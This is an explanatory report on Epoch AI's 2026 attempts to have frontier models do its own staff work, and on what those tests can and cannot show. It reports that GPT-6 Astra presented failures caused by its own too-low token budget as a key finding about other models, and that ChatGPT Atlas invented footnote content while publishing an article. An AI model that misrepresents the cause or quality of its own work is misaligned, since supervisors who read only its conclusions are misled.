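# Epoch AI's tests of frontier models on its own work, February to November 2026

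## What Epoch tested and the terms needed to follow it

In November 2026 Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that studies the progress of artificial intelligence, gave six AI models real tasks from its own work. They included Claude Fable 5.2, from Anthropic, and GPT-6.2 Astra, from OpenAI. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. The ECI is Epoch's scale of general capability and combines results from many tests.

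Epoch's index ranks two models above every other it has measured, but Epoch would not accept their work from a member of staff. These results are consistent because the index compares models with one another, while the test on Epoch's work compares each model with a fixed standard.

### Epoch AI

Epoch began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who collected data on hundreds of machine-learning models. According to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, they thought the industry had too much hype and too little evidence. A 2022 paper on the computing power used to train AI drew enough attention for the group to found an organization. The organization became an independent nonprofit with its own board in early 2025. Epoch AI (2026) reports that it had 21 full-time staff that year, raised $10.3 million and spent $5 million.

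Most of what Epoch publishes is data and short analysis. It keeps public databases of AI models, chips and data centers, and follows the construction of the largest data centers using satellite images and building permits. In 2025 it also published 38 "data insights" (brief findings, each built around one graph), 40 newsletter issues, and 14 reports and papers. The test tasks come from the work of making these products: drawing the graphics, writing the short reports, building the interactive tools, and researching the data centers.

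Donors pay for most of this, and the largest by far is Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI's *Funders*, its public list of donors and clients, shows nine grants from Coefficient Giving since June 2022, totaling about $47.8 million. Almost half of that, $22.7 million, came in October 2026. Epoch also does paid work, some of it for the companies whose models it tests. OpenAI commissioned the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, Google DeepMind and xAI have bought evaluations of their models, and the list includes a small 2024 pilot for Anthropic.

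Epoch lost some trust over its FrontierMath work. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) that the institute had disclosed OpenAI's funding only to contributors who asked, and he called this a mistake. OpenAI was also the only AI company with access to the problems, which Sevilla said lowered confidence in its models' results on them. Epoch now publishes its list of clients and looks for full editorial independence when deciding whom to work with.

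I̶t̶ is hard to see how any of this would have bent the tests on Epoch's own work.

The public list names no client for the tests, though it may leave out projects under $30,000. Epoch keeps part of its money in chip and AI stocks, so its finances would, if anything, gain from better results for the models. Bias is more likely to come from Epoch's staff, who set the standard for judging whether models can do the staff's own jobs.

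### Benchmarks, and why Epoch looked beyond them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. GPQA Diamond, a benchmark that Epoch runs, consists of hard science questions with four possible answers each. The model has to give its answer as a letter in a set format, and software checks the letter against the answer key. Epoch AI found that a few older models scored 13 to 15%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because they got the format wrong.

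Mechanical scoring makes it cheap to test each new frontier model. A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given time, so the models that qualify change often. GPT-6 Astra held the record on the ECI until Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, November 11, 2026).

A benchmark also stops being useful once the best models all score close to full marks, because it no longer separates them. Researchers call such a benchmark saturated. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, said on an Epoch AI podcast that GPQA Diamond lasted about two years, from the end of 2023 to the winter of 2025, and counted that as a success. Tom Adamczewski, an engineer on the team, meant MirrorCode, a programming benchmark, to be very hard, but said that models could already solve many of its early tasks before it came out.

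Epoch tested models on its own work because a high benchmark score may not carry over to a job. This problem is separate from saturation, which makes models harder to rank. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives several reasons why scores may not carry over. Researchers often base a benchmark's difficulty on what earlier models could do, without reference to how well people do the same tasks. They also tend to pick tasks that are easy to grade. Developers sometimes train their models specifically to score well on benchmarks.

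Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch, had argued in February, in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), that a benchmark has to run quickly, often, and without a person to grade the answers. Benchmark makers therefore end up with clean tasks that have checkable results, unlike much office work. Ho proposed giving up some rigor by testing models on tasks that people do at work, judging the results by eye, and repeating the tests as the models improve.

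Burnham is more optimistic about benchmarks, and said on the podcast that we are "living through a golden age of benchmarking". On this view, there is more to learn from testing as models become more capable, even if benchmarks answer a shrinking share of the questions people have. Burnham also worked on the October test of Epoch's own tasks, so support for the two methods overlaps. Testing models on Epoch's own tasks takes more labor per result and covers only one small workplace, but the judges already know what good work looks like because they do the same work themselves.

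### Two kinds of task, two kinds of model

A task is well-defined if someone can specify the correct result in advance. MirrorCode fits this definition about as closely as a task can. The model gets the documentation of an existing program and a copy that it can run but whose code it cannot read. It has to write a new program that produces exactly the same outputs, and it can check its work at any time by running both programs on the same input and comparing the outputs.

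A well-defined task can still be hard. One of the MirrorCode tasks that models can do is to rewrite a program of about 16,000 lines of code. Adamczewski guesses that this would take an experienced engineer several weeks without AI, but calls the guess extremely speculative.

An open-ended task, such as designing an experiment that will settle a question or choosing which of forty numbers belong in a chart, requires judgment about what a good result is. Nobody can write out a single right answer beforehand, though an experienced colleague can often recognize a bad attempt at a glance.

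Both kinds of task can take many steps at a real workplace, so Epoch needs to test models as agents. An agent is an AI model that works through a task step by step, using tools such as a browser, files and code. To publish an article, for example, an agent must open the draft, copy the text into the website's editor, move the footnotes and images, and check the page. A model that only answers questions could describe those steps, but someone else would have to carry them out.

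The models also differ in how people can access them. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra are closed-weight, meaning they are available only through services. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters (the numbers that are set during training and determine the model's output) and run it on their own machines. Open-weight models trail the leaders in at least some fields. In *The Epoch Brief* of October 23, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put the best open-weight models six to seven months behind on a version of the ECI for cybersecurity.

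### The employee standard

The employee standard is the quality Epoch would accept from a member of its staff. Hong and colleagues scored models against this standard using rubrics, which list the requirements on which Epoch would judge an employee's work. The score is the share of those requirements that the model's output meets. A score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task to AI, while a lower score means that someone at Epoch would have to reject or revise the work.

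An invented example shows how this differs from the usual ways of scoring AI. Suppose Epoch wants a chart that meets ten requirements, including the right data, labeled axes, a source line and the house colors. The best model's chart meets eight, a rival's meets six, and last year's best model managed four. The first model would lead a leaderboard, and its developer could announce that the top score had doubled in a year. But an editor would still send its chart back, because the title doesn't match the data and readers can't tell the lines apart.

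Suppose a freelance designer in a hurry also turns in a chart, and it meets seven requirements. A judge comparing the two charts prefers the model's, so the model counts as having beaten a human professional, even though the editor sends both charts back.

The two usual yardsticks are comparison with earlier models and side-by-side comparison with a person. OpenAI used the second for GDPval, a benchmark of realistic tasks from many occupations that took hundreds of experts to build. Ho pointed out in February that GPT-5.2 had already reached parity with industry experts on it, while the economic effects of AI remained muted. Parity here means that judges like the model's work about as well as the professional's. It doesn't measure how much of either an employer would actually use, which the employee standard addresses directly.

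An unweighted share of requirements met gives a missing source line the same weight as a false number, and Hong and colleagues warn that a model may get its score from the easier items. Averages over several tasks can also mislead. An average of 80% over five tasks could come from four perfect results and one complete failure, in which case Epoch could hand over four tasks to the model, or from five results of 80%, in which case it could hand over none.

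It is also unclear whether people meet the standard on their first try. Ho conceded that judging an AI's article on its first draft was a bit unfair, since Ho's own articles usually get plenty of comments from colleagues before they are published. The standard is also Epoch's own, and a firm that needed a rough chart for an internal meeting might have accepted the one that met eight of the ten requirements.

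### Three rounds in 2026

Epoch has tested AI against its own working standards three times. In February 2026 Ho tried to hand three tasks to AI and found none of the results good enough to use in practice. In October Epoch gave six models eleven tasks from five areas of its work, part of a collection it calls the Epoch Automation Reports, and Mantell and Stewart summed up the result as "not yet". In November Hong reported that six models, this time including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, also failed to meet the standard.

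## February 2026: a researcher tries to hand three tasks to AI

Epoch AI's newsletter published Anson Ho's essay about his own job on February 6, 2026. Ho thought that researchers who use benchmarks to predict automation learn a lot about tasks that are easy to score but little about the rest of office work. His main example was OpenAI's GDPval benchmark.

### How GDPval works

The name comes from gross domestic product. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) starts from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it selects the occupations that earn the most in total wages, keeping only those in which at least 60% of the tasks are digital. The resulting 44 occupations include lawyers, registered nurses, mechanical engineers, private detectives and concierges.

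People from these occupations wrote the tasks, based on work they had produced. They had 14 years of experience on average, and OpenAI accepted fewer than one in ten applicants. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and a finished product such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* gives the example of a report to a chief of police about buying new rifles. The average task takes a professional about seven hours. OpenAI published 220 of the 1,320 tasks. Ho estimated that the professionals' time alone would cost around $700,000, and the whole benchmark probably millions.

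To grade a model, OpenAI shows the model's work and the professional's, without labels, to another expert in the same occupation and asks which is better. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and two experts agreed about 71% of the time. The experts could sometimes guess which work was which, because Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

In the first round, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. Three months later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2, which is the parity with experts that Ho had in mind. That figure combines 49.8% clear wins with about 21% ties. The judges preferred the professional's work in the remaining 29% of comparisons.

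Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review the comparisons that the earlier GPT-5 had lost. The experts most often judged its work usable but weaker. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and a catastrophic product might contain a wrong diagnosis or recommend fraud. An employer can't tell in advance which products those will be, so someone has to read all of them.

### Why parity had not shown up in the economy

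Ho concluded that GDPval was failing as an early indicator of automation, because parity had come without much economic effect. The evidence for this was thin in February. OpenAI had announced GPT-5.2 only eight weeks earlier, and few companies reorganize their work that quickly. Patwardhan and colleagues had pointed out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy. They wanted a measure that would move before the economic data did, so they expected a gap between the two.

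In a 2026 survey by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos, one worker in five said that AI now handles most or all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. The most common such task was data analysis, reported by 7.1% of respondents.

Ho's explanation also fits GDPval only in part. He blamed the need to run evaluations automatically and often, but GDPval's main scores come from people who spend an hour on each comparison. OpenAI also trained an automated grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time, but does not treat it as a full substitute for them. GDPval's tasks are clean instead because each has to fit into one request and a set of files, so that one stranger can do the work and another can judge it.

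OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) acknowledges that the benchmark gives the model only one attempt, with no chance to revise a brief after a client's comments. It also acknowledges that real tasks often aren't clearly defined at the start. For example, a lawyer may have to talk to the client before deciding to write a brief. The benchmark leaves out work that depends on unwritten knowledge, a company's own software or conversations between people. Transformer added that it also leaves out what happens between tasks, such as meetings and building trust with clients.

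The best evidence for Ho's view comes from OpenAI's own experiment. Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to less than half their length, leaving out details such as where in the files to find the data and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mostly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

Their time figures suggest another reason for muted effects, which applies even if GDPval measures quality perfectly. A professional needs 404 minutes for an average task, and GPT-5 is about 90 times faster, but reviewing its work takes 109 minutes. The researchers assume that the professional then does the whole task by hand whenever the model's version loses to the human one, which happened 61% of the time for GPT-5. The expected total is about 360 minutes, a saving of 11%. GPT-5.2 is slower but scores higher, and with the same review time its expected total is roughly 265 minutes.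 Saving a third of the time on some tasks is useful, but it would be hard to see in national statistics within two months.

### The three trials

For his own test, Ho picked three tasks that people at Epoch had already done, mostly from his own work, and that he expected to be fairly hard for AI. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, having an agent attempt it and studying where it fell short. He counted a task as done only if he would use the result in practice, which was a rough form of the employee standard.

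The first task was to rebuild a website. About a year earlier, Epoch had released GATE, an economic model of how AI automation could affect growth. It has more than forty parameters, and the numerical method that solves it can become unstable. An interactive page lets visitors change the parameters and see the resulting graphs. Ho asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to build a replica as good as the published page. He gave it the paper, the live page with its documentation, descriptions of the graphs, and the allowed range of each parameter.

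Claude Code quickly produced a working website with wrong numbers. Growth in world output was far below that in the official simulation. It also moved oddly, starting at 5 to 6%, falling to 3% as automation increased and recovering around full automation. The site lacked a feature for comparing two sets of parameters. Ho could tell the numbers were wrong because he had the official simulation to compare them with. In ordinary work there would be no finished version to check against, and a visitor would have had little reason to distrust the graphs.

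For the second task, Ho asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article he had already written, on how well people had forecast AI progress in 2025. He gave the model the idea, the survey questions, the outcomes and all the results, plus links to recent newsletter articles as a guide to style. Its first draft had no graphs or links to sources, and it skipped some of the survey's questions. It also gave explanations it had no evidence for. Forecasters had underestimated progress on a cybersecurity benchmark, for instance, and the draft attributed this to the field getting less public attention than coding or math.

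Ho then gave two rounds of feedback, around forty comments of a sentence or two each. The model added graphs and links but misplaced some of the text in the graphs. The prose remained stiff, with many inaccuracies and unexplained terms. None of the errors was large, but there were so many that Ho preferred to start from scratch. According to Transformer, the older Claude Opus 4.1 had already matched or beaten human editors at much of their work on GDPval. GDPval's editors put everything a model needed into the request, while much of what Ho wanted was in his head and his comments did not convey all of it.

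The third task was the clerical work of publishing a finished article, which takes Ho about two hours. He copies the article from Google Docs into Substack, the platform that hosts the newsletter, and adds the footnotes by hand because they don't carry over. The version for Epoch's website needs a new file with the right labels, formatted tables and attached images.

Ho first tried Claude's extension for the Chrome browser. It clicked on the File menu and reported that nothing had opened, although Ho could see the menu. It couldn't select the whole text, so it copied the article block by block. After a restart, it scrolled down the page and read the article from screenshots, and Ho gave up on it. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser with a built-in agent, copied the main text into Substack, but it left out some footnotes, invented the content of the others and didn't use Substack's footnote feature.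 At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

Most of what went wrong in the publishing trial was simple error, and newer models have since replaced the ones Ho used in early 2026. Mollick (2026) wrote in November, in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, that the new model still falls well behind people in places, but no longer because of simple errors or hallucinations.

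### The forecasts

Ho estimated when AI would succeed at each task on its first try. For the article, a first try includes the two rounds of comments.

| Task | Agent or model in the trial | Chance of success by the end of 2026 | Even odds by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rebuild the GATE interface | Claude Code | 10% | Late 2027 or early 2028 |
| Write an article from supplied data | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
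| Publish an article on Substack and the website | Claude's browser extension, then ChatGPT Atlas | 10%, working very slowly | Mid-2028 |

Two of the forecasts use measurements by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The best horizons in February were around six hours and had been doubling about twice a year. Ho inferred that models would manage tasks of about a day by December, while he thought a person would need several days to rebuild the GATE page. But two doublings of six hours make 24 hours, or three working days. On the trend alone, rebuilding the page looked more achievable than Ho's 10% suggests. His low figure depends more on the details of the job, such as unstable numerical code and bugs that only appear when many people try the site.

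METR had found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks done by looking at a screen and clicking, but grew at about the same rate. A five-hour horizon would therefore be three to seven and a half minutes on such tasks. Reaching the two hours needed for Ho's publishing job would take between four and a little over five doublings. At two doublings a year, that would happen between early and late 2028, with Ho's estimate of mid-2028 in the middle of the range.

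METR has become more guarded about such trends. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

Ho had no trend to extend for the article and admitted that he was relying on intuition. He expected AI to get much better at the data analysis and graphs that had held Claude back, but he expected AI companies to focus on other tasks. The United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with a median pay of $133,000, and only around 350,000 writing jobs at roughly $70,000. Good writing is also hard to define, which makes it hard to train for. Ho therefore gave the latest date to a task he finds easier than building the website. He attributed this to Moravec's paradox, the observation that AI is often good at what people find hard and bad at what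 they find easy.

### How far to trust the trials

Three tasks and one judge are too few to estimate a success rate. Ho ran each agent only once or twice, so even an agent that can do a task half the time could easily have failed. He also knew that he was judging an AI, and in the article trial he was comparing it with his own published work. GDPval's graders had these last two problems to a lesser degree, if at all. But Ho knew what the GATE graphs should look like and what the footnotes had said, which an outside grader would have had to look up.

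The trials probably understate what the models could do. Ho said that he could have done much more to improve the models' results, and that heavy users such as Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, may get far more out of the same tools. Patwardhan and colleagues found that GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points when they gave it instructions that included converting its files to images and checking them before submitting. With a similar instruction, Claude might have caught its misplaced graph labels, but it still would not have known which explanations Ho would find convincing.

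Ho accepted the limits because he wanted to know what AI could do for him as he normally used it, in the time he had. This is reasonable to measure, as long as nobody takes the results as the most the models can do. He also hoped that economists, lawyers, mathematicians and others would repeat the exercise with three tasks of their own, which would make up for the small sample. At Epoch, Hong and colleagues expanded the idea into the October test.

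### Why three automated tasks would not make an automated job

Ho's last even-odds date is early 2029, but he did not expect to lose his job then. He argued that once AI can do a task, people spend their time on whatever it still can't do, and that becomes the new bottleneck. For example, Epoch's staff write questions before podcast interviews. If Claude wrote better questions, the hard part would become following the guest's answers and asking good follow-ups on the spot. Nobody lists this as a separate task today, because the person who writes the questions also does the interview.

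Ho concluded from this that people who say a job is "just" one activity, and then predict when AI will master that activity, usually name too early a date, because people often discover a bottleneck only when they run into it. His view was tentative, and he did not think such bottlenecks would protect anyone's job forever. He expected his work to look much the same for a year or two, and AI to take over large parts of it between 2027 and 2029. He expected his job to last a few more years after that.

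The argument is strongest for someone like Ho, a senior researcher with plenty of other work to move on to. Transformer raised the case of people just starting out. Junior lawyers learn by drafting memos, and if AI drafts them, a firm may decide not to hire junior lawyers. The bottleneck still shifts, but to work that beginners can't do yet.

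## October 2026: six models attempt eleven tasks from Epoch's work

Ho's February trials relied on one researcher's opinion of three pieces of work. Kelly Hong and Greg Burnham kept the idea for their October test, but gave more tasks to more models and scored the results against written requirements. The test addressed whether AI can go from narrowly scoped tasks to messier, open-ended jobs, a question Burnham had listed first in Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*.

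### What the models had to do

The eleven tasks came from five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design, which includes planning experiments. In Ho's trials, the GATE website was an interactive data tool, and the article on forecasts was close to a short research report. None of the five areas obviously covers moving a finished article into Substack, a clerical job that both browser agents had failed at in February.

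According to Mantell and Stewart, each model started with about the same context as a new hire and had its own workspace and Google account. The account matters because much office work happens in shared documents and spreadsheets.

Other tests of professional work give the model less to find for itself. GDPval's requests come with the files needed for the job. APEX-Agents, a benchmark built by investment bankers, consultants and lawyers, is closer to Epoch's test. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* explains that APEX-Agents tasks come with many unrelated files and applications, so the model has to work out which are relevant. But about 90% of those tasks end in a text response, whereas Epoch also wanted graphics and working tools.

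The models got one attempt at each task and no human help. A new hire would ask a colleague what the chart is for, show someone a draft and fix it. Ho had earlier given Claude two rounds of comments on its article. The October models knew about as much about Epoch as a new hire, but had to meet the standard for staff work without such help. That made the test hard, but it is a fair way to find out whether Epoch can hand over a task with no further involvement.

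### How the marking worked

Hong and colleagues write that Epoch judges the models by the same standards it expects of human work. Their summary, *We tried to automate Epoch*, doesn't identify who wrote or applied the rubrics. It also omits the weight of each item, so a reader can't tell whether a model missed small repairs or the main point of the task.

Epoch AI has advertised for a researcher to find challenging real-world tasks, devise rubrics, and update both as AI improves. The advertisement doesn't mention the Automation Reports, but it suggests that Epoch sees writing rubrics as work for its own research staff, who may also have written the rubrics for these tasks.

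The same standard applies to people, but the summary gives no rubric score for any employee's work, including that of the Epoch designer who carried out at least one of the tasks. Suppose staff usually scored 85% on a first attempt and reached 100% after a colleague's comments. A model at 65% would then be 20 points behind a person working under the same conditions, and the lack of comments would account for the other 15 points. If staff usually scored 100% on a first attempt, the model would be 35 points behind. The October scores can't show which of these cases is right.

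The rubric also makes complete success much rarer than the average score suggests. Take a task with ten requirements, and assume that a model has the same chance of meeting each one and that the chances are independent:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
| --- | --- |
| 65% | 1% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Real requirements aren't independent. Whether a model understands the request affects several of them at once, so complete successes should be more common than in the table. The general pattern still holds on other tests. AA-Briefcase is a benchmark of 91 tasks set in multi-week office projects. Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of its requirements than any other model but met all of them on only 3% of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*.

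This is one reason to agree with Hong and colleagues that 65% doesn't necessarily mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work. On the table's assumptions, a model could improve from 65% to 90% and still fail most tasks, then pass most of them after gaining another five points.

### The scores

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, 65%, although Fable 5.1 was three points behind Astra on the ECI. The open-weight models struggled even on well-defined tasks.

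Epoch's two accounts of the result differ slightly. Mantell and Stewart write that no model could "reliably" meet the standard, which leaves room for an occasional success. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or revised every task if a person had submitted it, which implies that no attempt succeeded. By either account, Epoch could not hand the work over to the models.

The tie at the top is also less exact than two identical numbers suggest. If a model's scores typically vary by 20 points from one task to another, which is my assumption only in the sense of being a round figure,

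 the average over eleven tasks has a standard error of about six points. A different set of eleven tasks could easily have put either model several points ahead.

The way Epoch averages the scores could matter too, because eleven tasks can't divide evenly among five areas. If Epoch averages within each area first and then across the five, the only task in an area counts for 20% of the total, while each task in an area of three counts for less than 7%.

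The leading closed-weight models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis. They did worse when they had to pick up a pattern from examples, design an informative experiment or interpret its results. Ho had predicted part of this in February, when he expected data analysis and graphs to improve faster than writing.

The open-weight results look roughly like the closed-weight results from earlier in the year. In February, Claude Code failed at a fairly well-defined task when it built a GATE website with wrong numbers. On Epoch's cybersecurity index, the best open-weight model in October, GLM-5.3, ranked between OpenAI's leading models from March and April. If the lag in cybersecurity carries over to office work, one would expect open-weight models in October to have trouble with well-defined tasks. But the two kinds of work have little in common, so the lag may well not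 carry over.

In research design, Hong and colleagues found that the models could generate promising directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. Turning a direction such as "test whether models do better when they reason for longer" into an experiment requires choosing the models, the questions, the number of runs, and a spending limit. It also requires some idea of which result would change anyone's mind, and a bad choice on any of these points can spoil the rest.

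### A pilot experiment with missing answers

GPT-6 Astra made one such bad choice when it ran a pilot experiment on other AI models. It had to set a token budget, the maximum amount of text that each model could produce in a run. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning counts toward the budget. If a model uses up its budget before it answers, the run ends without an answer.

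Astra set the budget too low for the models it was evaluating, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, although the low budget had caused them.

Counting missing answers as wrong can make equally good models look very different. Suppose the pilot compares two models that would each get 80% of the questions right if they had enough tokens. One reasons at length and runs out in 40% of its runs, while the other is brief and runs out in 4%. With equal numbers of runs, 22% of all answers are missing. If those count as wrong, the first model scores 48% and the second 77%. A reader would conclude that the second is far better, but the gap comes from how much each model writes.

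A token limit can be a legitimate part of an experiment. A company that has the budget only for short responses may want to know which model does best within that limit. But the researcher then has to choose the limit for that reason and report the result as performance under that limit.

Astra could have found the mistake easily. The software researchers use to query a model normally records whether a response ended because it reached the limit. Astra could have checked the blank runs, raised the budget and repeated a few of them. Researchers usually run a pilot to find problems like this before the main experiment, so finding that the budget was too low would have been a good result.

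The false finding is worse than the low budget, because a supervisor would notice many blank answers, but one who read only Astra's conclusions might believe them. Much of the other work could still have earned credit on a rubric, since code that runs and tables that match the data are useful even when the conclusion is wrong.

Epoch had met a similar problem earlier that month in InnovationEval, a test of whether AI agents can discover a new machine-learning technique. The agents tried to match the improvement that human researchers had achieved in a recent paper the models had never seen. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) reported that the agents achieved at most 15% of that improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Owen and Bye warn in the subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise".

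### Two charts of the same material

The other failure Hong and colleagues describe was in graphic design. They gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's style and asked it to design a graphic. It produced a graph too cluttered with information to communicate effectively. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart.

The examples didn't help enough because a finished chart doesn't show the data that the designer left out. A model can copy the chart's colors, fonts and title placement. But to learn that Epoch's designers leave out most of what they could include, it would have to compare each chart with the material behind it, or guess.

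Epoch was judging whether the graphic suited its own publications, and its designers know that better than anyone else. A specialist might still prefer the crowded version because it has all the numbers.

Hong and colleagues chose these two failures to illustrate the results. The six models each attempted all eleven tasks once, for a total of 66 attempts, so two examples can't show how common either kind of mistake was. They do help explain how a capable model can meet many requirements and still turn in something that Epoch wouldn't use.

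### The chart task that Epoch dropped

Fable 5.1 has trouble designing graphics, which involves deciding what readers need to see, but it is much better at simpler charts. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the evaluation because the model could usually produce an acceptable chart on its first try. Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work.

Such a task no longer separates the best models, and every extra task takes time to run and mark, so it is reasonable to remove it. The job advertisement suggests that Epoch plans to keep changing its tasks as AI improves, which makes sense for ranking the strongest models.

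Removing the basic chart task is a problem for measuring how much of Epoch's work AI can do. If the eleven tasks are the ones left after the removal, and Fable 5.1 would have scored 100% on the basic chart, putting it back would raise the model's average only from 65% to about 68%. The conclusion would change more, from "no model can do any of these tasks" to "one model can do one of these twelve tasks".

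The effect grows if Epoch keeps removing tasks. In the following invented example, Epoch starts with twelve tasks and drops each one as soon as a model can usually do it. The tasks that remain are the harder ones, so the average score on them barely moves:

| Round | Original tasks that AI can now do | Tasks still in the test | Best average on those tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1 of 12 | 11 | 65% |
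| Second | 4 of 12 | 8 | 65% |
| Third | 8 of 12 | 4 | 65% |

AI had taken over two-thirds of the original work, but the last column shows no change. In every round, Epoch could truthfully report that no model met its standard on the tasks in the test.

Hong's report, which Epoch AI's *Publications* dates to November 17, found that no model met the standard. Unless Epoch put the basic chart back for that round, this finding leaves out a task that an earlier model could already do. Readers can still use it to judge whether newer models had caught up on the remaining tasks, but not to estimate what share of Epoch's work is beyond AI.

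Epoch may also select for difficulty when it first collects tasks. Ho had picked tasks he expected to be fairly hard, and Epoch asked for "challenging tests" in the job advertisement. If Epoch chose the October tasks the same way, even the original collection would have been harder than a random sample of its work.

Epoch has already proposed a way to avoid the problem. In _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026), named after a catalog of about 1,000 US jobs, Denain, Kwon and Ho listed more than sixty tasks involved in AI research. They rated how far AI automates each task, from 0 (no use) to 5 (little or no human involvement), and suggested tracking the fraction of tasks automated over time. Tasks stay on the list after they are automated and still count toward that fraction.

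Making a basic chart would probably rate a 3 on their scale, where AI does large parts of the work under close direction, or a 4, where it completes most of the task and a person approves the result. A 5 would be hard to justify while Epoch only partly automates the step, since someone still has to catch the bad charts from a model that succeeds "most of the time."

Hong and colleagues were open about removing the task and cited the removal as evidence that AI is taking over some of their work, but they didn't discuss how it affects later results. Reporting the number of retired tasks next to each new average would solve most of the problem.

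### How much the design can support

Eleven tasks give only a rough estimate of how often a model succeeds. A model that fully meets the standard in one out of five attempts at tasks like these would still fail all eleven about 9% of the time. With a success rate of one in ten, it would fail all eleven about 31% of the time. If every October attempt fell short, that would be strong evidence against a model usually succeeding, but weak evidence against it occasionally succeeding.

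Epoch explains the small number of tasks by saying that they take more work to evaluate than most benchmarks and better represent real jobs. Three attempts at each task would mean evaluating 198 results instead of 66. These reasons justify a small test, but they don't make its averages more precise.

The single attempts also can't show how much a model's work varies from one try to the next. AA-Briefcase uses one attempt per task too, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, but luck averages out more over its 91 tasks. Epoch removed the basic chart because Fable 5.1 usually succeeded at it, but one attempt can't show that a model usually succeeds. A model that could do one of the other eleven tasks 60% of the time would fail its only attempt 40% of the time, and Epoch might then keep the task as unsolved. Hong and colleagues' summary doesn't address this. One attempt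 does match how an employer would like to use AI, since checking five versions of a report could take longer than writing it.

Epoch is more careful about the fact that all the tasks come from one employer, and its researchers conclude only that current models "cannot yet replace workers, at least not at Epoch". Epoch publishes research for a critical audience, and its work depends heavily on judgment about what is interesting and true. A company that mostly needs routine spreadsheets might be able to hand over far more of its work. The *Remote Labor Index* (2025) takes its projects from freelance work in a wider range of fields, including game development, architecture and product design. Epoch's narrower test has the advantage that its staff know exactly what they would have done with each result.

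That same closeness makes the marking harder to trust. GDPval's graders compared unlabeled work but still sometimes recognized the AI's. Hong and colleagues don't say whether Epoch's graders knew they were marking a model's work. If they did, they might have been stricter because their own jobs were in question, or more lenient because the work was impressive for a machine.

Rubrics limit this kind of bias when a requirement is concrete. Two people will nearly always agree on whether a chart has a source line, but they may disagree about whether it is cluttered or whether an experiment is informative. The models did worst on work that depends on this sort of judgment, so some of the gap between well-defined and open-ended tasks could come from the graders. Grader bias is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because some mistakes are obvious to any grader, such as treating blank answers caused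 by a low token budget as a finding about the models.

Ho had acknowledged the problem in February, when he called the approach "subjective AI evaluation on realistic tasks" in his essay for Epoch AI. *APEX-v1-extended* (2025), a benchmark of 400 cases from banking, consulting, law and medicine, instead uses a panel of AI models to apply its rubrics and checks their grades against human grades. This makes the marking more consistent, but the AI graders may overlook the same things as the models they grade.

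Epoch could test its own graders without much trouble. It already has a designer's chart and a model's chart for the same task, so it could add the other five models' attempts, remove the names, and ask someone who hadn't seen any of them to grade all seven.

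## November 2026: Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models are tested

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the middle of the month, so both models that had tied for first place in October were out of date. Hong's report on the new models appeared on November 17.

Epoch therefore had at most eight days with the public version of Fable 5.2, and probably fewer with GPT-6.2 Astra, which is very little time to write new tasks and rubrics, run six models and mark the results. Its website also lists the Automation Reports as one of its benchmarks, next to MirrorCode and the ECI, which suggests that Epoch plans to run the same tasks on new models as they come out. So the November round probably reused most of the October tasks. This is a guess from the dates, and early access to either model would have given Epoch more time.

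### The two leading models

Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens (what the model reads) and $40 per million output tokens (what it writes). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, calls this considerably cheaper than Fable 5.1 and quotes Anthropic as saying the new model generates output up to 30% faster.

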